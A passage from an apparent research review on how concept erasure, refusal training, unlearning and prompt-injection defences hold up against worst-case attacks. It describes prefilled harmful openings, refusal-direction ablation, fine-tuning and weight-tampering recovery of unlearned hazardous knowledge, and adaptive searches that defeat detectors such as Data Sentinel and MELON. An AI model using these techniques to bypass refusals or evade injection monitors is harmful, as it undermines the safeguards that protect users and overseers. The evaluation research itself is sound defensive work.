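With inverted starting noise, Receler did no better than the methods without adversarial training. Its adversarial training had covered text, so it didn't help when the prompt was empty. The white-box version of the attack brought concepts back in 94.4% of Receler's pictures with an empty prompt, compared with 59.7% when the prompt named the erased concept. The attacker doesn't need the exact original model. Starting noise made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought concepts back in 90.5% of pictures from a Receler model built on version 1.4.

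This last attack is the hardest to interpret, because the attacker starts with a picture of the concept and often gets much the same picture back. It resembles asking a language model to repeat a harmful passage. As Weng and colleagues acknowledge, the starting noise carries information about the picture, so a high success rate doesn't show how much of the concept the model retains. Testing a generator that was never trained on the concept would help to show how much comes from the noise alone. A generator that will work from a supplied photograph is still useful to someone who wants to edit that photograph into a prohibited one.

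Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that, during image generation, finds the part of the image linked to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. Against an attack using white-box starting noise and an empty prompt, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 94.4% to 42.2% on Receler and from 92.9% to 35.1% on ESD. They ran the same attack with and without the defence, and did not test one adapted to it.

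Other researchers have found the same weakness in image generators. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) reports that earlier attacks succeeded much less often against erasure methods with adversarial training. Yet just giving the models a picture alongside the ordinary text prompt brought back one erased object, a parachute, more than 69% of the time on average.

A more recent comparison, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), covers nine erasure methods and five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A new method, CeFlune, had the lowest average attack success rate at 23.7%, followed by an older method, STEREO, at 28.1%. These figures are averages over attacks, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. An attack that optimises only the starting noise and leaves the prompt unchanged succeeded more than half the time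 against STEREO and every other method except CeFlune. The same researchers designed both CeFlune and this attack, so CeFlune's lead needs independent testing.

### Failures without an attack

An optimised prompt may work only because of the starting noise, which is set by the seed. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues objected in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) that earlier prompt attacks worked only for one fixed seed, so a user who ran the same prompt with another seed might not get the concept. Their attack, RECORD, searches over the tokens of a prompt one position at a time, using the model's gradients to narrow the choice. A prompt that works with many seeds is much better evidence that the model can still draw the concept than one that works with a single seed.

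Even without an attacker, the random seed can determine whether an erased model fails on a prompt. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran 200 prompts for nudity on erased models, once with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds each. ESD failed on 28 of 200 pictures (14.0%) with the fixed seed and on 510 of 4,000 (12.75%) with the random seeds. The fixed seed therefore gave a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate, but a poor indication of which prompts were safe. When they tried new seeds on only the prompts that ESD had passed, nudity returned in 7% of pictures. The same test on UCE gave 25%.

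At a failure rate of 7% per picture, a user who tries 20 seeds on one of those prompts has up to a 77% chance of at least one failure, since $1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 0.77$. The average chance across prompts is lower if a few of them produce most of the failures.

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train erased models. Training starts from random noise, but eventually most starting points no longer produce the concept, so training on them has little effect. They added a small worst-case search to the erasure process by drawing 20 starting points at a time, using a classifier to find the four most likely to produce the concept, and training on those. This cut the rate at which the concept appeared on apparently safe prompts from 7% to 2% for ESD, and from 12% to 6% for Receler, which already trained against adversarial prompts. It also lowered the success rates of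 attacks that optimise prompts. They note that they have not certified a worst case, because very rare starting points could still bring the concept back.

Testing with narrowly worded prompts also hides failures. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), researchers erased "cat" and then asked for cats by other names. The entries below show the share of pictures in which an image-recognition model identified the requested subject.

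| Prompt | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 14% | 47% | 5% |
| Kitten | 100% | 29% | 73% | 2% |
| Tabby | 99% | 38% | 56% | 5% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% | 64% | 14% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% | 69% | 12% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Panther | 84% | 42% | 68% | 15% |

ESD's rate more than triples when the prompt says "British Shorthair" instead of "cat", without any optimisation. Part of the gap between plain and optimised prompts therefore comes from test sets that ask for the concept in only one way. M-ErasureBench always used the category's exact name, so its plain-prompt rates for ESD and UCE are probably lower than a wider range of ordinary wording would give. A developer can find failures like these with a better list of prompts, which is much easier than running an attack.

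### Whether the concept is still there

A failed erasure can leave the model with the concept intact, or with only traces of it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways erasure might work. A method may interfere with guidance, so that the word "dog" no longer leads to a dog although the model could still draw one. Or it may change the model much more deeply, making pictures of dogs so unlikely that the model can't produce them even when steered towards them, and draws the nearest thing it still can.

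Both kinds of model give a dogless picture when someone asks for a dog, so plain prompts can't tell them apart. Lu and colleagues tried several other ways of bringing the concept back, which they call probes, on ten objects and three art styles. They used UCE, two versions of ESD, and four further methods:

- RECE repeats UCE's edit on new embeddings that still bring the concept back.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.
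- Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then retrains the model against them.

ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the others. Every row of the table except the last gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
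|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Optimised prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Half-drawn picture | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy on unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

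All seven methods score below 5% with plain prompts, so an average-case evaluation would rate them about equal. With learned embeddings, their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2%.

For the half-drawn pictures, Lu and colleagues had the original model complete 10 of its 50 steps and the erased model finish the rest. This gives the erased model some help, because the early steps settle much of the layout, but a UCE model with Van Gogh's style erased reproduced the style after only five steps by the original. All seven erasure methods were tested with the same help, and the model erased with gradient ascent still produced the concept only 3.2% of the time, so the test does distinguish between methods.

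The extra-noise probe searches without gradients. It adds some noise back after each denoising step, so the image can move further from its usual path, and keeps the best of several attempts. On some prompts and seeds, it recovered the concept from models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO after optimised attacks had failed. These two methods had the best results overall in the comparison, but their erasures were still incomplete.

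A single probe can be misleading. With RECE, optimised prompts recovered the concept 7.2% of the time, close to the 6.5% for gradient ascent, but learned embeddings recovered it 58.2% of the time. STEREO resisted every search over inputs but still produced the concept in 21.2% of the half-drawn pictures.

Lu and colleagues also covered part of a picture of the erased concept and had each model fill it in. The task vector model restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned embeddings. The classifier results from this probe are less useful. They range only from 61.7% to 69.1%, probably because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part left uncovered.

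Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as would happen if generation were still directed towards the concept but ended at something similar. The ESD models' substitutes were more varied. They concede that this test can mislead, since interference with guidance can also produce consistent substitutes. The conference version of their paper adds a probe in which a classifier steers generation towards the concept.

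The results fit the two descriptions fairly well. UCE and ESD look like interference with guidance, while gradient ascent looks more like removal. Gradient ascent also made the model less accurate on unrelated concepts, but general damage can't explain the large gap between those concepts, which the model still drew recognisably 52.2% of the time, and the erased one, which it drew at most 6.5% of the time in the probes that the table lists.

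The strength of the attack also matters. Three research teams used textual inversion against some version of ESD, with different concepts, judges and settings, and their recovery rates ranged from 31.8% to 91.1%. A low rate from one run of one probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

### Bringing a concept back by retraining

A user with the weights can also retrain the erased model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested two ways of doing this on models edited with ESD and UCE. One was DreamBooth, which adjusts a generator's weights to fit a few example pictures. The other ran ESD's procedure in reverse to strengthen the erased concept. After only light retraining with either method, erased concepts often returned with much of their visual quality. Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept for certain prompts without removing it.

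Retraining alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. People use DreamBooth to teach a generator subjects the generator has never seen, such as a particular pet, so it could have taught the erased concept from scratch. The reversed version of ESD has a similar weakness, because its training signal comes from the original model's predictions, which contain the concept. A more useful test compares how fast an erased model relearns a concept with how fast a model that never had the concept learns it. If the erased model is much faster, the difference measures what the erasure left behind. The same question arises for language models trained to forget something.

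Pham and colleagues excluded retraining from their threat model because they thought it a trivial way to undo an erasure. The exclusion makes sense for a generator on a company's servers, where users can't change the weights, but hobbyists routinely retrain public models. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) presents a retraining attack that works across different model designs, and recommends that developers include resistance to relearning when they evaluate erasure.

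### What robust erasure costs

The erasure methods that best resisted Lu and colleagues' probes also did the most harm to the rest of the model. Under three methods, learned embeddings recovered the erased concept less than 7% of the time, and the edited models drew unrelated concepts recognisably 52% to 60% of the time. Under the other four methods, they did so 70% to 75% of the time. For rough comparison, the unmodified model drew the target concepts recognisably 78% of the time.

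The damage may be worst for concepts that resemble the erased one. In the cat experiment, Receler blocked kittens and tabbies far better than ESD or UCE did, but it also blocked most lynxes, tigers and panthers. The model still drew houses and hot-air balloons perfectly, so a test on unrelated subjects would have found no side effects. Whether this matters depends on the concept. A developer who erases nudity may accept losing some related images, while one who erases a single artist's style presumably wants to keep other art from the same period.

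Picture quality can also get worse. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, SalUn had the fewest failures before they applied their own technique, and nudity returned in only 1% of its pictures from apparently safe prompts. But its pictures had the worst quality of any method's and matched their prompts least well. Its score on FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, was 22.97, against 17.83 for the unmodified model and 18.12 for UCE. Pham and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, which was the setting they found hardest to get round, could change a picture's content entirely.

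However, the loss of picture quality that comes with robustness varies. With apparently safe prompts, nudity returned in 4% of pictures from a method called ACE, against 25% from UCE, and ACE's FID of 18.45 was only slightly worse. When Komaei Koma and colleagues trained on the worst starting points, ESD and Receler became more robust and their picture quality improved slightly. ACE's failures fell to 0.5% with a small loss of quality, as its FID rose from 18.45 to 18.97. For EAP, another erasure method, failures fell from 25% to 10% but FID rose from 16.70 to 17.75. In their tests on erased objects, the same change barely improved erasure, since plain prompts already recovered almost nothing, but Receler's accuracy on the other nine objects rose from 72.5% to 79.9%.

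## Refusal training and unlearning in language models

Developers have two main ways to stop a trained language model from giving out dangerous knowledge. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it declines certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. In unlearning, they try to remove the knowledge.

Models trained to refuse and models that have undergone unlearning usually do well in an average-case evaluation, but often do badly under a worst-case search. This is not very surprising for refusal training, which isn't designed to remove knowledge. Its depth depends on how many routes to the knowledge it blocks. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so it fails if the knowledge is still there, but a successful attack is not enough to show that it is.

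### Refusals in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position $k$ it gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $\pi(v \mid x, y_{<k})$, which depends on the request $x$ and the tokens $y_{<k}$ already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used these probabilities to find where in an answer refusal training changes a model. They collected 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken model. They then went through the answers token by token and compared the predictions of a refusal-trained model with those of its base model, the version before that training. Their measure was the KL divergence:

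$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

$D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so refusal training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

That is enough to pass an average-case test. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

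$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the model never gives the answer, even if the second factor is still 1. The base models also readily completed a refusal once it was started for them. When Qi and colleagues began the base Llama model's answers with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

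Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to explain something dangerous and then refuse halfway. When developers instead reward the model for its own answers, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so it isn't trained to recover from them.

An attacker can exploit this by supplying the start of the answer, which is easy when the weights are public and has been possible through some companies' interfaces. With no attack, the refusal-trained Llama model gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model answered harmfully 42.1% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 256 examples designed to make it refuse even after starting a harmful answer. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful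 text and then turned into a refusal.

| Attack on the same 330 requests | Success before deeper training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Many samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little general usefulness, and $D_k$ rose at later positions. The gain was largest against the attack the new examples imitated. The optimised text came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box search over tokens that tries to make a compliant opening more likely. This is a poor way to attack a model trained to recover from such openings, and an attacker who knew about the training would target later parts of the answer. The 18.4% may therefore be well below what an adapted search would find.

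Later work has extended the effect further into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method raised the average suppression of harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harmful content become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when read at certain marker tokens. A model that keeps writing such an answer may therefore still have the information it would need to stop.

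Fine-tuning undoes shallow refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The deeper training didn't prevent this. A modified training procedure that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values ended with a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because anyone who has the weights can choose a different procedure.

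### A direction that carries refusal

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They found such a direction in each of 13 public chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model warned that yoga could be dangerous.

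Removing the direction requires no harmful answers, so it can't have taught the models any. Whatever knowledge came out was already there.

On a test of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 7B complied with 7.0% when asked directly and 79.2% with the direction removed. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 0.0% and 4.4%. Llama's increase was small because the test kept each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. It is poor evidence of a deeper safeguard, since an attacker with the weights can delete those instructions. Without them, and with the direction removed, Llama complied with 62.9%. The 0.0% was measured with the system prompt in place, so subtracting it from 62.9% could overstate the effect of removing the direction.

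A single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects. Some components of refusal also remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. These findings still fit the view that refusal is separable from the knowledge it protects.

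### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects closely related to weapons knowledge. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%, and a high score counts as a failure. RMU, a leading unlearning method, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on other text.

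*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO, and with refusal training on the same subjects. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
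| Certain directions removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Up to 2.4% of the weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples without the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU did worse than ordinary refusal training against every attack in the table. NPO held up best, but the model lost six points on a general knowledge test.

The attacks with optimised text show how a weak search can make an intervention look more thorough than it is. Earlier tests had found that GCG didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues argue that the noise RMU adds to the activations makes the standard version of GCG fail, much as hidden gradients had made attacks on image classifiers fail. When they adapted the search to RMU, the score rose by 24 points.

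Some of the regained accuracy may come from regained skill at guessing rather than knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, so guessing could partly explain NPO's scores of 40% to 46% without fine-tuning. It can't explain RMU's 64.7%, which matches the original model's score.

Recovery doesn't always require access to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising relevant keywords in the prompt recovered between 30.7% and 54.4% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, on average, across six methods. This was nearly twice as much as repeated sampling recovered.

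### Tampering as a test of depth

A tampering attack changes a model's weights or activations instead of its input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama-3 model, targeting its knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method. The last column is a score for written answers to general questions.

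| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
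| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The best prompt attack added an average of 4.5 points across the eight methods, and the best tampering attack added 34. Even the small gains from prompts may overstate how much knowledge was recovered, since the best prompt attack also added five points to the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. A tester who tried only prompt attacks would have reported a two-point gap for representation rerouting and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

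TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, was the only method to withstand most of the fine-tuning. But it left a model that could barely write fluently, so the method's resistance is of little use. The fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 updates and 128 examples. A single update raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues also tested whether developers can use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. They saved each method's model at eight stages of training and added one public model, for 65 in all. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. In a separate analysis, Che and colleagues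 predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included.

Fine-tuning results are therefore a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but they are often far higher than the best prompt result. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning reached 66% and the best prompt 28%. A better prompt search might narrow that gap, or prompts might really be less effective than fine-tuning. The 65 models came from a single base model, and many were successive stages of the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. In a similar experiment on nine chat models, most of them trained to refuse, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but there were too few models to establish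 a correlation.

### Recovered or relearned

As with retrained image generators, a language model that answers hazardous questions after fine-tuning on hazardous text may have relearned the answers rather than recovered knowledge it still had. Relearning is less likely if the fine-tuning is short, but no specific number of updates separates the two.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids the problem. They start with a set of facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and have a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so a large improvement on the remaining facts must come from information still in the weights. They report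 a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts, after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same fine-tuning}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the methods did little damage to the rest of the model.

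Two further experiments support this reading. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the remaining names reached only 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also stored the birth years using only the first half of a model's layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the facts were certain to remain in the model. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and the fine-tuning brought it back to 83%.

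If a model stored each hidden fact in a different place, fine-tuning on some facts might not reveal the others, so a low recovery rate on the test doesn't prove that the facts were removed. The test also doesn't apply to a skill like programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

Recovery rates also depend on the choice of facts. For the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen those facts would have a rate of about 31% if the original model scored close to 100%, so these two methods may have removed the facts almost completely. Many evaluations of unlearning teach a model fictional facts and then remove them, and their results may not carry over to knowledge from the original training.

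Researchers now use several other controls:

- The attacker can leave the weights alone. Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's full accuracy by removing one direction per layer, and a few dozen directions could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions.
- The attacker can compare a targeted change with a random one of the same size. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), adding a chosen direction to the activations recovered almost all of the forgotten knowledge, but random directions recovered much less.
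- The attacker can fine-tune on unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) complicates this control, because it finds that recovery depends largely on whether the new text resembles the forgotten text in sentence structure. Two texts can be unrelated in content but alike in form.
- A tester can compare relearning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did this with speech models trained on one language and then switched to another. They relearned the first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it. Old traces helped, but most of the relearning was ordinary learning.

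Work on more robust unlearning has begun to adopt these tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split of the facts to evaluate its own method, which draws on minor components of a model's internal representations. More drastically, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, so that knowledge hidden in the old weights cannot carry over directly. It then compares the new network's relearning speed with that of a model trained on filtered data. Existing methods still perform poorly. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), repeats the finding that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does.

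### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove hazardous text before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of their data and some on filtered data. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

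They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects unchanged.

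Before any tampering, however, circuit breaking had done better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, and also when the prompt included 16 worked examples. A ranking based on prompt attacks can therefore put the shallower intervention first.

Filtering may work better still when it removes individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Token filtering was also about ten times more robust to fine-tuning than RMU.

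A model can learn about a dangerous subject from text that data filters miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training on all the data and steering what the model learns about that subject into a dedicated set of weights, which the developer then erases.

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can find the text, and someone who already has it may not need the model much.

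Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to jailbreak than those trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can emerge without depending on any particular document.

### What slow relearning shows

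In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that the amount of fine-tuning a model resists can be a misleading measure of how deeply refusal training or unlearning has changed it, because the same model can learn quickly or slowly depending on how its weights are written down.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the product $ab$ of two weights. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes that product by approximately

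$$-\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,L'(ab)$$

where $L'$ is the slope of the loss. With $a = b = 1$, the bracket equals 2. With $a = 8$ and $b = 1/8$, the product and therefore every output is the same, but the bracket is about 64 and the first step moves the product 32 times as far.

Large language models contain many such pairs of weights. Rosati and colleagues rescaled them in two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then fine-tuned each version on some of the WMDP biology questions.

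| Model | Updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Accuracy on other questions after 293 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's speed disadvantage and made the unfiltered model the slowest of the four, so slow relearning is weak evidence that knowledge is missing. Fast relearning is also weak evidence that knowledge was hidden, because a model may already have the features it needs to learn the answers quickly. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about the right answers but, for this reason, learns them in a single update.

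They go too far when they call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found "simply artifacts" of how the weights are written. Their attack ran for 293 updates, against 10,000 in the original experiment, and used a different training procedure. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on new questions, although that difference is uncertain with three runs of each. The slowed unfiltered model also gives the same answers as before when asked directly.

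Someone who downloads a model may care only how much work it takes to get its dangerous knowledge, not whether that knowledge was recovered or relearned. A fair measure of that work has to let the attacker choose good settings. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress a subject during the original training, tunes the attacker's learning rate before measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to match an unfiltered model. But a single learning rate can't fully compensate for rescaling the weights, which speeds up training for some weights and slows it for others. A stronger test would also let the attacker rescale the weights first, which takes one pass over part of the model and no extra training or data.

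## Twelve language model defences retested by adaptive attackers

Most people who attack a language model can't fine-tune it or edit its activations, so they have to rely on the text they give it. Developers have built many defences against such attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them with much stronger attacks. The developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but in the retest most had rates above 90%.

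Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The rest are meant to stop prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can act through tools, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions might send private files to a stranger.

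### The defences and their first tests

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. RPO uses gradients to find wording for the system prompt that blocks known jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign instead fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks with representation rerouting, a method researchers have also used for unlearning. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions that appear in data.

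Four more defences are filters, separate models that check text for attacks and block whatever they flag. These are Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a checking model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably caused by the material it read rather than the user's request.

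Nasr and colleagues say that developers usually test such defences by replaying a fixed set of known attacks, or by running a generic search like GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Meta-SecAlign's developers, for example, reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a simulated workplace where an agent does ordinary tasks while reading material that an attacker has altered, and a program checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. Data Sentinel's developers did test some hand-designed adaptive attacks, as well as GCG, and reported that their defence missed almost none of them.

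### One search loop in four forms

All the attacks in the retest follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, and uses the most promising ones to guide the next round of proposals. The four forms of attack differ mainly in who or what makes the proposals.

- In the gradient form, the model's gradients suggest which tokens to replace. The team used this only against RPO, because it considers gradient attacks on text still unreliable.
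- In reinforcement learning, a language model with no safety training proposes an input, sees the response and its score, and tries again, five times in a session. The team ran 32 sessions for each request and trained the attacking model towards the proposals that scored well.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. A plain pass or fail would give the search no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
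- People can run the loop themselves. More than 500 joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls before revising their text.

Almost all the early proposals from the reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel failed. Partway through training, the attack found a few that partly worked, and it then improved quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have wrongly reported that the defence was robust.

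Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the score. Against StruQ, one scored well by taking advantage of a general tendency of language models, but its success revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

### What the retest found

The team tested four of the defences outside AgentDojo. Attacks on RPO succeeded 96% of the time with gradients and 98% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task from the one it was given. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

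Prompt attacks barely worked against Circuit Breakers in the earlier unlearning experiments. The result here suggests that those attacks may have been too weak, although the tasks were different.

An evolutionary search attacked the other eight defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, so it has its own column. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate of one fixed attack and the second is the success rate of the search.

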